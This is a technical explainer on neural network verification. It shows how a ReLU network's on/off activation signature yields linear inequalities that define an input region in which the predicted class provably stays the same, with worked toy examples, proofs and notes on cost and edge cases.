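# Deriving a guaranteed same-class input region from a neural network's activation signature

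## What an activation signature is and what the guarantee says

An activation signature is a record of which neurons in a neural network are on and which are off while the network processes one input. In networks made of ReLU units, a widely used kind of neuron, this record translates into linear inequalities on the input. Together with a condition on the output, these inequalities describe a region in which the network provably assigns the same class to every input. The region always contains the original input, but in trained networks it is often very small.

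This subject is part of neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements about networks instead of testing them on sample inputs. Demand for these proofs comes mainly from aviation, robotics and other areas where a regulator or engineer needs more than a good average score.

### The classifier

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in an image, and picks one class from a fixed list. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then outputs the pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases. In everything that follows, they stay fixed and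 only the input varies.

The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its weighted sums are the scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the predicted class and can be left out of the analysis.

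Some networks choose the class with the lowest score rather than the highest. In ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions, each network has five outputs, and the lowest determines the advisory. Changing the sign of every score makes the usual rule apply. ACAS Xu is a standard test case for verification and appears again in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verification programs.

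A hidden neuron is on for an input if its pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) instead counts a pre-activation of exactly zero as on, while *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) allows either state at zero. The choice affects only inputs on the border between two regions.

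### Signatures and patterns

A toy network shows the bookkeeping. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two classes, A and B. Write a₁ to a₄ for the outputs of its hidden neurons N₁ to N₄. The pre-activations are then

- N₁: x₁ − x₂
- N₂: x₁ + x₂ − 2
- N₃: 2a₁ − a₂
- N₄: a₂ − a₁ − 1

and the scores are a₃ for class A and a₄ + 3 for class B. Four inputs give these results:

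| Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations of N₁ to N₄ | Activation signature | Scores (A, B) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 3, −1, 6, −4 | on, off, on, off | 6, 3 | A |
| (1, 0) | 1, −1, 2, −2 | on, off, on, off | 2, 3 | B |
| (4, −1) | 5, 1, 9, −5 | on, on, on, off | 9, 3 | A |
| (1, 4) | −3, 3, −3, 2 | off, on, off, on | 0, 5 | B |

The activation signature is the on/off state of every hidden neuron on one input. Two inputs with the same signature can be in different classes, as (2, −1) and (1, 0) are, so a proof that the class stays the same has to involve the output as well as the signature. Inputs in the same class can also have different signatures, as (2, −1) and (4, −1) do.

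All the inputs that share one full signature form an activation region. Some combinations of states have no region. If N₁ and N₂ are both off in the toy network, then N₃ has pre-activation 0 and N₄ has −1, so both must be off too, and no input can produce "off, off, on, off". *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) makes the general observation that only some on/off combinations can occur in a given network.

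A requirement on fewer neurons is often more useful than the whole signature. A decision pattern fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free. A full signature is a decision pattern that fixes the state of every neuron. An input follows the pattern "N₁ on, N₂ off" if it turns N₁ on and N₂ off, whatever the states of the other neurons.

Two types of pattern matter later, closed patterns and layer patterns. In a closed pattern, every neuron that feeds into a fixed neuron is also fixed. "N₁ on, N₂ off" is closed, since only the raw inputs feed N₁ and N₂. "N₃ on" by itself is not closed, because it leaves N₁ and N₂ free. A layer pattern fixes neurons in only one hidden layer and leaves the earlier layers free, as "N₃ on, N₄ off" does.

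The support of a pattern is the number or share of inputs in a dataset that follow it. In the table, "N₁ on, N₂ off" has a support of two and "N₃ on" has a support of three. Support is a rough guide to how much a pattern covers in practice, but it does not measure the volume of a region.

### Regions with flat sides

A linear inequality such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 divides the input space along a flat boundary, and the points that satisfy it form a half-space. The boundary is a line when there are two inputs and a flat 783-dimensional surface when the inputs are the 784 pixels of a small digit image, but the algebra is the same. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any overlap of convex sets.

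A polytope is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Some authors use the word only for bounded shapes and call unbounded ones polyhedra. Writers on neural networks use both words, usually with little distinction between them.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that every activation region is convex. Inside each one, the network computes a single linear function ("linear" here allows an added constant). They also warn that activation regions are often confused with linear regions. A linear region, in their usage, is a connected part of input space on which the network's slope does not change. It can consist of several neighbouring activation regions whose linear functions agree, and it need not be convex. The distinction matters for proofs because the convenient list of inequalities describes an activation region, which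 may be only part of a linear region.

Mathematicians still study these regions for their own sake. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) starts from the same division of input space into flat-sided pieces and examines which sets of patterns persist under small changes to the weights.

### The guarantee

The property of the output that one wants to preserve is the output condition, or postcondition. The usual one is "class c has the highest score". The guarantee then has this form:

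*For all inputs x: if x satisfies the inequalities, then the output condition holds for x.*

For the toy network and the starting input (2, −1), the guarantee is that class A has the highest score for all inputs with x₁ − x₂ > 1.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. These inputs form the guaranteed region. Of the inputs in the table, (2, −1) satisfies both inequalities, while (1, 0) fails the first and has class B. The input (4, −1) fails the second, so the guarantee does not cover it, but its class is still A, which shows that the inequalities are sufficient for class A but not necessary.

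An "if … then" guarantee is true but useless when no input satisfies the "if" part. Starting from the signature of a real input rules this out, because that input lies in the region. The guarantee is still only about the label the network gives, which may be wrong. If the network classifies a handwritten 1 as a 2, the method can still prove that the network gives the label 2 throughout the region.

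Testing gives a weaker kind of knowledge, because it shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tested. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) extracted an on/off pattern over one layer of 32 neurons in a digit classifier. The network correctly classified all 917 training images that matched the pattern as 2s, but only 94.66 percent of the held-out images that matched it.

Deliberate attacks search for a small change that flips the class, but they cannot prove that none exists. As Singla and Feizi explain, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound. A failed attack gives no bound. One benchmark in the contest Ladner and colleagues describe contains tasks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding.

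Proofs about networks more often concern a ball of fixed radius, which is the set of all inputs within that distance of a given input. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the ball is a box in which every pixel may move up or down by up to the same amount. The person who poses the problem picks the radius beforehand. In the same contest, for instance, each traffic-sign image has five problems, one for each preset radius, and the answer to each is yes or no.

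The network's weights, rather than a chosen radius, determine the shape of a signature's region, which may extend far in one direction and barely at all in another. This helps when the network is robust to some changes and sensitive to others, because a ball can be no larger than the most sensitive direction allows. But a ball is easier to interpret. An engineer can use a statement like "No change of up to five brightness levels per pixel alters the label", but not several hundred inequalities over 784 pixels.

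### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a set. It takes in the network, a description of the input set (the precondition), the output condition, and usually a time limit. It then searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, the condition holds. If it finds one, it returns that input, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the failure. It may also run out of time or stop without determining whether the condition holds.

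Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman use the verifier Marabou this way. To prove that class c wins, they query Marabou once for each rival class, looking for an input in the set on which the rival scores higher than c. The proof is complete when Marabou shows that no such input exists for any rival.

Verifiers can have bugs. The contest rules give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, because the organisers consider a wrong proof much worse than a missing one. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so an input extremely close to a boundary can fall on either side depending on the machine and the software.

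The network is linear within one complete activation region, so that case doesn't need a general verifier. One becomes necessary once some neurons are free to be active or inactive.

### Where the idea comes from

The method grew out of program analysis. A program with "if" statements can take many paths, and each path has a path condition, the set of constraints on the input that make the program follow it. Symbolic execution collects these constraints by running the program on symbols instead of numbers. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that a ReLU unit amounts to an "if" statement that returns the pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. One run of the network then corresponds to one path through a program, and the signature lists the branches taken.

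They used this for an attack, looking for a pixel they could change so that the image kept its activation pattern but the network gave it a different label. Turning a single pixel black in one image of a 3 made the network classify it as an 8. So the toy network's problem with (2, −1) and (1, 0) also occurs in a trained classifier. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) later formalized the analogy with rules that carry a linear function and a path condition through the network together, one ReLU at a time.

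*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) turned the attack into a guarantee. It likewise compares a signature to the path a program takes through its branches, and it borrows the notion of a precondition, a requirement on the input that is enough to guarantee a stated result. In ordinary verification, the user supplies both the precondition and the output condition and checks whether the first implies the second. Here the user supplies only the output condition, and the method infers a precondition from the states of the neurons. The paper calls a precondition an input property when it is a convex set of inputs.

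Other researchers had derived the same polytopes in a different way. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used them to explain decisions. All inputs in one polytope share a linear classifier, so its coefficients explain each of those decisions exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, wrote the polytope as an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden neuron, and restricted it to the part that belongs to a given class. This part is the guaranteed region of a full signature. Their aim was to fit a ball inside it, and they trained networks so that a larger ball would fit around each training point. Singla and Feizi also derived distances from the polytope. Lee and colleagues studied the stability of the network's slope rather than its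 class.

So the geometry was already known before 2019. The work on property inference treated the region itself as the result and examined which neurons can be dropped from the pattern without losing the proof.

The most direct use is proving robustness, since changing an input cannot change its class as long as it stays inside the region. The inequalities can also explain a decision for a whole set of inputs, at least when the network has few input variables and they have names, such as the speed of an aircraft. A pattern at an inner layer can split a hard proof into two easier ones, from the input to the pattern and from the pattern to the output. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman list further applications since 2019, including repairing networks and monitoring them while they run.

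The first steps are to run the network on an input, record the signature, and derive the inequalities from it. The next steps are to add the output condition, measure the resulting region, try to enlarge it by relaxing requirements the proof does not need, and check the final claim independently of the program that produced it.

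## Turning the signature into linear inequalities on the input

A ReLU unit is linear while it stays on and while it stays off. So as long as every hidden neuron keeps its state, each pre-activation in the network, at any depth, equals a weighted sum of the raw inputs plus a constant. Requiring a neuron to keep its state then imposes one linear inequality on the input, and the main task is to find the weights and constants.

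### The procedure, layer by layer

Let Wₖ be the matrix of weights in layer k, with one row per neuron, and let bₖ be the list of biases. Starting from an input x₀:

1. Run the network on x₀ and keep every pre-activation.
2. For each hidden layer k, write down a mask Mₖ. This is a square matrix whose diagonal has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the layer's pre-activations by Mₖ has the same effect as applying ReLU to them, both for x₀ and for every other input with the same states.
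3. Set V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁. For each later layer, compute Vₖ = WₖMₖ₋₁Vₖ₋₁ and aₖ = WₖMₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The pre-activations of layer k are then Vₖx + aₖ.
4. For each hidden neuron, take its row r of Vₖ and its constant a from aₖ. If the neuron is on, add r·x + a > 0 to the list of inequalities. If it is off, add r·x + a ≤ 0.

(The letter a now stands for constants. In the toy network of the previous section it stood for neuron outputs.)

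Vₖ is the product WₖMₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ … M₁W₁, in which the masks zero out the outputs of neurons that are off. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, derived the polytope this way to search it for misclassified inputs. They also allowed for the application's limits on the input, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. These limits are linear inequalities too, so the region is still a polytope.

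Lee and colleagues write the same inequalities in terms of gradients. The row r is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input, and a is the pre-activation at x₀ minus r·x₀. Any software that trains neural networks can compute gradients, so it can also produce the inequality for a chosen neuron.

### A network with four hidden neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two classes and no biases. Call the neurons u, v, p and q, and use the same letters for their outputs. The pre-activations are

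- u: x₁ − x₂
- v: x₁ + x₂
- p: 0.5u − 0.2v
- q: −0.5u + 0.1v

and the scores are p − q for class 1 and q − p for class 2.

On the input (1, −3), u has pre-activation 4 and is on, while v has pre-activation −2 and is off. The second layer therefore receives 4 and 0. This gives p a pre-activation of 2 and q a pre-activation of −2, so p is on and q is off. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network predicts class 1.

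The first-layer mask has diagonal entries 1 and 0. It keeps u's row of weights, (1, −1), and replaces v's row with zeros. Multiplying the result by the second-layer weights gives p the row (0.5, −0.5) and q the row (−0.5, 0.5).

| Neuron | Pre-activation as a function of the input | Value at (1, −3) | State | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | x₁ − x₂ | 4 | on | x₁ − x₂ > 0 |
| v | x₁ + x₂ | −2 | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 |
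| p | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 2 | on | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ > 0 |
| q | −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | −2 | off | −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0 |

The inequality for p is half the one for u. The inequality for q requires x₁ − x₂ to be at least zero, which u's inequality already ensures. Both second-layer inequalities are redundant, and the activation region is

x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

This region is a right-angled wedge that extends downwards without bound from its corner at the origin, so it contains (100, −300) as well as (1, −3). Inside it, class 1 scores 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and class 2 scores the negative of that, so the network predicts class 1 throughout the wedge. Most networks need a further inequality to guarantee that the class stays the same.

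### Why closed patterns give convex regions

A full signature fixes every hidden neuron, so it is automatically a closed pattern. Gopinath and colleagues prove the result for all closed patterns:

*If a decision pattern is closed, the inputs that follow it are exactly the inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per fixed neuron: r·x + a > 0 for each neuron that must be on, and r·x + a ≤ 0 for each neuron that must be off. The region is therefore convex.*

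The proof is by induction on depth. Neurons in the first hidden layer take weighted sums of the raw inputs, so their pre-activations are linear regardless of the rest of the network. Each fixed neuron in that layer is in its required state exactly when its inequality holds.

Let N be a fixed neuron in layer k. Assume that the input puts every fixed neuron in the earlier layers in its required state, and that the pre-activations of those neurons are linear functions of the input. N's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the outputs of the neurons that feed it, plus a bias. Because the pattern is closed, it fixes all of those feeding neurons. The ones that are off output zero, and the ones that are on output their pre-activations, which are linear by assumption. N's pre-activation therefore has the linear form r·x + a, and N is in its required state exactly when its inequality holds.

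An input that satisfies every inequality therefore matches the signature in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the last. For the same reason, an input that matches the signature in every layer satisfies every inequality. Each inequality describes a half-space, so the region where they all hold is an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex.

The guarantee requires that any input satisfying the inequalities also produces the neuron states in the signature. In their appendix, Gopinath and colleagues argue in the other direction, from states to inequalities. They assume that an input follows the entire pattern, show that each fixed neuron then equals the ReLU of a linear function, and leave the rest to the definition of ReLU. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives the missing argument layer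 by layer for full signatures.

A deeper inequality describes its neuron only where the earlier inequalities hold. At (1, 0.9), for instance, p's inequality is satisfied, since 0.5 × 0.1 is positive. But v is on at this input, with an output of 1.9, so p's real pre-activation is 0.05 − 0.38 = −0.33 and p is off.

The induction breaks down as soon as a pattern fixes a neuron and leaves one of its feeding neurons free. Suppose the pattern requires p to be off and leaves u and v free. The pre-activation of p is then

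0.5·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.2·max(0, x₁ + x₂),

and no single row r and constant a reproduce this for all inputs. The region isn't convex either:

- At (−4, −4), u and v are both off, so p has pre-activation 0 and is off.
- At (4, 2), u is 2 and v is 6, so p has pre-activation 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and is off.
- At (0, −1), halfway between them, u is 1 and v is 0, so p has pre-activation 0.5 and is on.

Some patterns that are not closed still have convex regions. "p on" is one of them, since p is on exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for convexity that a program can check from the network's wiring without using the weights.

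### Removing redundant inequalities

Redundant inequalities are common because neurons in one layer depend on the same neurons in the previous layer. Stargalla and colleagues give the example of a network with inputs x and y and six hidden neurons. The first three neurons have pre-activations x, y and −y, and outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃. The other three have pre-activations n₂ − n₁ − n₃, n₂ and n₃. For an input such as (1, 2), the procedure produces six inequalities, but x > 0 and y > x imply all the others. The last neuron's inequality is 0 ≤ 0 because the third neuron, its only input, is off.

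In larger networks, linear programming can find the redundant inequalities. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function over the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. To test r·x + a ≤ 0, we maximise r·x + a subject to the remaining inequalities. If the maximum is zero or less, every input that satisfies the others also satisfies this one, so it can be removed. If the maximum is positive or the value has no upper limit, the inequality must stay. For an inequality of the form r·x + a > 0, we minimise instead and remove it if the minimum is not negative.

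Solvers work with non-strict inequalities (≤ and ≥), so in practice each strict inequality becomes non-strict. This adds to the region only border points, where at least one neuron's pre-activation is zero. Such a neuron outputs zero whether it counts as on or off, so the linear formulas remain correct.

The tests have to run one at a time, with each redundant inequality deleted before the next test. In the four-neuron network, the inequalities for u, p and q all describe the same side of the same line, so any one of them makes the other two redundant. A program that tested all four inequalities against the original list and then deleted every redundant one would lose all three. Only x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 would be left, and this half-plane contains (−3, 1), where both scores are zero and class 1 does not win.

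The order also affects which inequalities remain. Starting with the last layer and working backwards deletes the inequalities for q and p and keeps those for u and v. Starting with the first layer keeps q's inequality instead of u's. Both orders give the same region, but a reader who wants to know which neurons limit it would get a different answer from each.

If the input has fixed limits, a test that takes less computation than a linear program may identify many redundant inequalities. When every entry of x lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible value of r·x + a is a plus the sum of the positive entries of r. If this total is zero or less, the inequality r·x + a ≤ 0 is redundant.

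Deleting redundant inequalities is optional, because the proof holds with the full list. Describing the polytope by its corners instead is usually impractical. Singla and Feizi note that each corner of a region in D dimensions is a point where D of the inequalities hold with equality, so every choice of D inequalities from the list is a candidate. For 100 neurons and 10 input dimensions, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ choices.

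### Pre-activations of exactly zero

Gopinath and colleagues use the input (1, −1) as their example, where v's pre-activation is exactly zero. They count zero as off, so (1, −1) has the same signature as (1, −3) and lies on the edge of the same wedge. Singla and Feizi use the opposite convention, which puts (1, −1) in the neighbouring region, made up of all points except the origin where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ ≥ 0. Both regions are valid, but (1, −1) is on the edge of each, so neither leaves any room on one side of it.

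Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, also count a zero pre-activation as off. They explain that mixing strict and non-strict inequalities keeps the regions from overlapping, so each input belongs to exactly one. They mention that other researchers record three states, for negative, zero and positive pre-activations.

A careless implementation can issue a false guarantee when a pre-activation at x₀ is exactly zero. Croce and colleagues write each inequality as the sign of the pre-activation at x₀ times (r·x + a) ≥ 0, and they assume that x₀ is not on a border. Numerical software normally returns 0 as the sign of 0. For x₀ = (1, −1), v's inequality would then become 0 ≥ 0 and exclude nothing, while the mask would still treat v as off. The computed region would be the half-plane x₁ ≥ x₂, which contains (1, 0.9). The frozen formula gives class 1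 a score of 0.05 there, but the real scores are −0.14 for class 1 and 0.14 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2.

Croce and Hein consider such border inputs irrelevant in practice because they have zero volume. The borders do have zero volume, but a pre-activation can also be zero throughout a large region. In the four-neuron network, u and v are off whenever x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both negative, so p and q receive only zeros and their pre-activations are zero on a quarter of the plane. This case is harmless because the row r and the constant a are also zero, so the inequality excludes nothing under either reading. An implementation should therefore check whether r is zero whenever a pre-activation is zero. If r is not zero, the program has to choose a state for the neuron and use it in both the mask and the inequality.

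### Activation regions and linear regions

Four neurons could in principle have 16 combinations of states. In this network, only six occur:

| States of u, v, p, q | Score of class 1 |
|---|---|
| off, off, off, off | 0 |
| on, off, on, off | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ |
| off, on, off, on | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ |
| on, on, on, off | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ |
| on, on, off, off | 0 |
| on, on, off, on | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ |

The score of class 2 is always the negative of the score of class 1. Two of the activation regions have the same linear function, namely zero, but they touch only at the origin. Whether they form one linear region or two depends on the definition of a linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, which give different counts for the two small networks:

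| Definition | Four-neuron network | Six-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region: all inputs with one signature | 6 | 7 |
| Proper activation region: the same, leaving out regions with no area or volume | 6 | 5 |
| Convex region: the fewest convex pieces that fit together face to face, with one linear function on each | 6 | 4 |
| Open connected region: pieces with one linear function count as joined only if they share more than an edge's end | 6 | 3 |
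| Closed connected region: touching at a point is enough | 5 | 3 |
| Affine region: all inputs with one linear function, connected or not | 5 | 3 |

The counts never increase from the top of the table to the bottom, and Stargalla and colleagues show that this holds for every ReLU network. They also list published errors caused by mixing up the definitions. For example, an algorithm that Wang proposed in 2022 does not produce the kind of region that Wang had defined.

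In the six-neuron network, an activation region can be much smaller than the linear region around it. The network's output is n₄ − n₅ + n₆, where n₄, n₅ and n₆ are the outputs of its second layer. For the input (−1, −1), the procedure gives the region x ≤ 0 and y < 0, where the output equals −y. But the output also equals −y wherever y < x. The full linear region therefore spans 225 degrees around the origin, while the activation region spans only 90.

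No single set of linear inequalities describes the larger region exactly, because the region isn't convex. It contains (−2, −0.5) and (2, 1.5) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5), where the output is 0 instead of −0.5. A proof covering the whole region would have to split it into several convex pieces.

Comparing gradients can't replace comparing signatures, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, two inputs can have the same gradient and still lie in separate linear regions, with regions between them where the network computes different formulas. When they count the linear regions that contain a dataset's points, they use the number of different gradients as a lower bound and the number of different signatures as an upper bound.

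### Convolution, residual links and max-pooling

The procedure so far assumes that each layer multiplies its whole input by a matrix and then applies ReLU, but image classifiers usually contain other operations. Croce and Hein mention that these also produce piecewise linear networks but "require special care", and they restrict their derivation to this simpler case.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. Each output is still a weighted sum, so the theorem and the inequalities still apply unchanged. But the layer is hard to write as a matrix because the matrix is so large. A convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a colour image has only 1,728 weights, but for an image of 224 × 224 pixels its full matrix would have about 4.8 × 10¹¹ entries, nearly all zero. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the matrix formula for fully connected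 networks and a different computation, described below, for convolutional ones.

A residual link adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the block receives Vx + a and its layers turn this into V′x + a′, the sum is (V + V′)x + (a + a′). The addition creates no new inequality. A ReLU after the addition gets its inequality in the usual way. A closed pattern that fixes this ReLU must also fix the neurons that feed into it through the link.

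Max-pooling outputs the largest number in a window, so its state is the position of that number. Once the position is fixed, the operation copies one linear function. Keeping the number at that position the largest requires an inequality against each of the others, or N − 1 inequalities for a window of N. A layer with 200,000 outputs and 3 × 3 windows therefore adds 1.6 million inequalities. Some are redundant when the pooling follows a ReLU, because a neuron that is off outputs zero and cannot exceed a positive maximum.

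Average pooling is linear and adds no inequalities, so Lee and colleagues used it to replace the max-pooling layer when they adapted ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with residual connections.

The method also works for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The only change is that the mask uses that constant in place of 0. The method does not extend to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because they have no linear pieces.

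### The cost of the inequalities

Each inequality has one coefficient for every number in the input, so a network with N hidden neurons and D inputs needs N × D coefficients, plus N constants. The four-neuron network needs eight coefficients. Lee and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 300 neurons each. It needs 940,800 coefficients, which fit in less than four megabytes.

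Photographs are much larger. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With a million hidden neurons, the list has about 1.5 × 10¹¹ coefficients, which take up about 600 gigabytes at four bytes each if a program stores the zeros too. Storing only the non-zero coefficients helps in the early layers of a convolutional network, where a neuron with a 3 × 3 filter can depend on as few as 27 input numbers, but deeper neurons depend on more of the image.

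Computing the coefficients also takes time, because each step multiplies a matrix with D columns, whereas an ordinary pass multiplies a single column. In the digit classifier, the three hidden layers after the first take about 212 million multiplications instead of 270,000. Croce and Hein therefore understate the arithmetic when they say that V and a are available from one pass through the network with only slightly more effort than usual.

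Lee and colleagues avoid explicit matrix products by building a second network with the same weights, in which the masks of x₀ replace the ReLUs. This network is linear everywhere. For every neuron, an input of all zeros gives the constant a, and an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives a plus the i-th coefficient. Computing all the constants and coefficients therefore takes D + 1 passes, which can run in parallel.

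In the four-neuron example, the input (0, 0) gives zeros throughout, (1, 0) sets p to 0.5, and (0, 1) sets p to −0.5. These are the coefficients in the table above. With (0, 1), u has pre-activation −1, and the frozen mask passes it on even though a ReLU would replace it with zero.

Lee and colleagues timed their method on the digit classifier, using a training procedure that needs all the coefficients at every step. A step took 0.027 seconds with their method, 0.31 seconds when they computed the gradients neuron by neuron, and 0.0013 seconds in ordinary training, which doesn't compute the coefficients. Their method was therefore about 12 times faster than the neuron-by-neuron computation but about 20 times slower than ordinary training.

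They could not compute the full set of coefficients for 299 × 299 pixel photographs on their single graphics card, so they trained on a random sample of input positions. This gives a fair estimate of the coefficients' average size, but it doesn't work for a guarantee, because an inequality with missing coefficients describes a different half-space.

A program doesn't have to hold the full list of inequalities in memory. It can compute any single neuron's inequality with one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it can produce inequalities as needed and discard them afterwards. To check whether a second input lies in the same activation region, the program can run the network on that input and compare the two signatures, without computing any coefficients.

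Starting from a known input also avoids the much harder problem of counting the network's linear regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that this counting is intractable under standard assumptions, for all six definitions of a linear region and even with a single hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one linear piece. Computing the inequalities for one region takes a number of steps that grows only with the size of the network and the input, because running the network on x₀ has already selected one of the 2ᴺ possible combinations of states for N neurons.

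## Adding the condition that the class stays the same

Inside an activation region, every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Which of two scores is higher can change within the region, so inputs with the same signature can belong to different classes. Requiring the predicted class to keep the highest score gives further inequalities on the input, which are added to those that define the region.

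### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden neurons, whose outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) serve directly as the scores of classes 1 and 2. On the input (2, 1), both neurons are on and class 1 wins by 2 to 1. The signature gives the inequalities x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0. The input (1, 2) satisfies both, but there class 2 wins. The scores are equal along the line x₁ = x₂, which cuts the region in half. Adding x₁ − x₂ > 0 keeps the half that contains (2, 1), so the guaranteed region is

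x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0.

These two inequalities imply x₁ > 0, which can go. The network has four activation regions in all:

| States | Region | Scores | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ and x₂ | 1 on one side of x₁ = x₂, 2 on the other |
| on, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ and 0 | 1 throughout |
| off, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | 0 and x₂ | 2 throughout |
| off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 and 0 | a tie throughout |

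The same cases occur in trained networks. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, plotted a two-class network with 20 hidden neurons, which divide a square of inputs into 91 regions. The line between the classes passes through some of the regions, and each of the others belongs to one class. Because the network is continuous, the pieces of the line join up from one region to the next. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) has a proof that, where a region contains part of the decision boundary, that part is flat and runs from one point on the region's border to another. (This leaves aside regions like the last one in the table, where the scores tie everywhere.)

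How often the boundary cuts the starting region depends on the network and the input. Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, found that the boundary cut 53 of 127 starting regions in a small diabetes classifier. Xu and colleagues looked for misclassified variants of 50 digit images, changing each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the variants they found lay in the same activation region as the original image. Croce and Hein, who search for misclassified inputs one region at a time, report that a region typically contains an input that the network assigns to a rival class.

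### Proposition 1

Gopinath and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1 of their 2019 paper. Write F(x) for the list of scores that the network computes on x. Let P be a convex output condition, meaning that the score lists that satisfy it form a convex set, and let x₀ be an input whose output satisfies P. Then there are a matrix V and a list of constants a such that:

- **(A)** F(x) = Vx + a for every input x that has the activation signature of x₀.
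- **(B)** The predicate "x has the signature of x₀, and P holds for Vx + a" is an input property.

They give no separate proof, but the proof takes only a few steps. Part (A) is the previous section's layer-by-layer calculation, extended one more layer to the scores.

For part (B), suppose that x satisfies the predicate. By part (A), Vx + a is the network's actual output on x, so P holds for that output. We still need to show that the inputs that satisfy the predicate form a convex set.

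The inputs with the signature of x₀ form a convex region, and the overlap of two convex sets is convex. So it is enough to show that the inputs for which P holds for Vx + a form a convex set. Take two of them, x and y, and any point tx + (1 − t)y on the segment between them, with t from 0 to 1. Since a = ta + (1 − t)a,

V(tx + (1 − t)y) + a = t(Vx + a) + (1 − t)(Vy + a).

The right-hand side is a point on the segment between Vx + a and Vy + a. Both ends satisfy P, and P is convex, so this point also satisfies P. The argument works for any V, including one that sends many inputs to the same output.

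Whether P is convex affects only the shape of the region. Even if P is not convex, every input that satisfies the predicate has an output that satisfies P.

### Writing "class c wins" as inequalities

Let v_c be the row of V that belongs to class c, and a_c its constant. Class c has the highest score when, for every other class s,

(v_c − v_s)·x + (a_c − a_s) > 0.

With K classes this makes K − 1 inequalities, so a digit classifier needs nine. The order of the losing classes does not matter, so no inequalities compare them with each other.

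When the class with the lowest score is chosen, as in ACAS Xu, the differences change sign: (v_s − v_c)·x + (a_s − a_c) > 0. Each ACAS Xu network chooses among five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), so guaranteeing that the advisory stays the same requires four inequalities.

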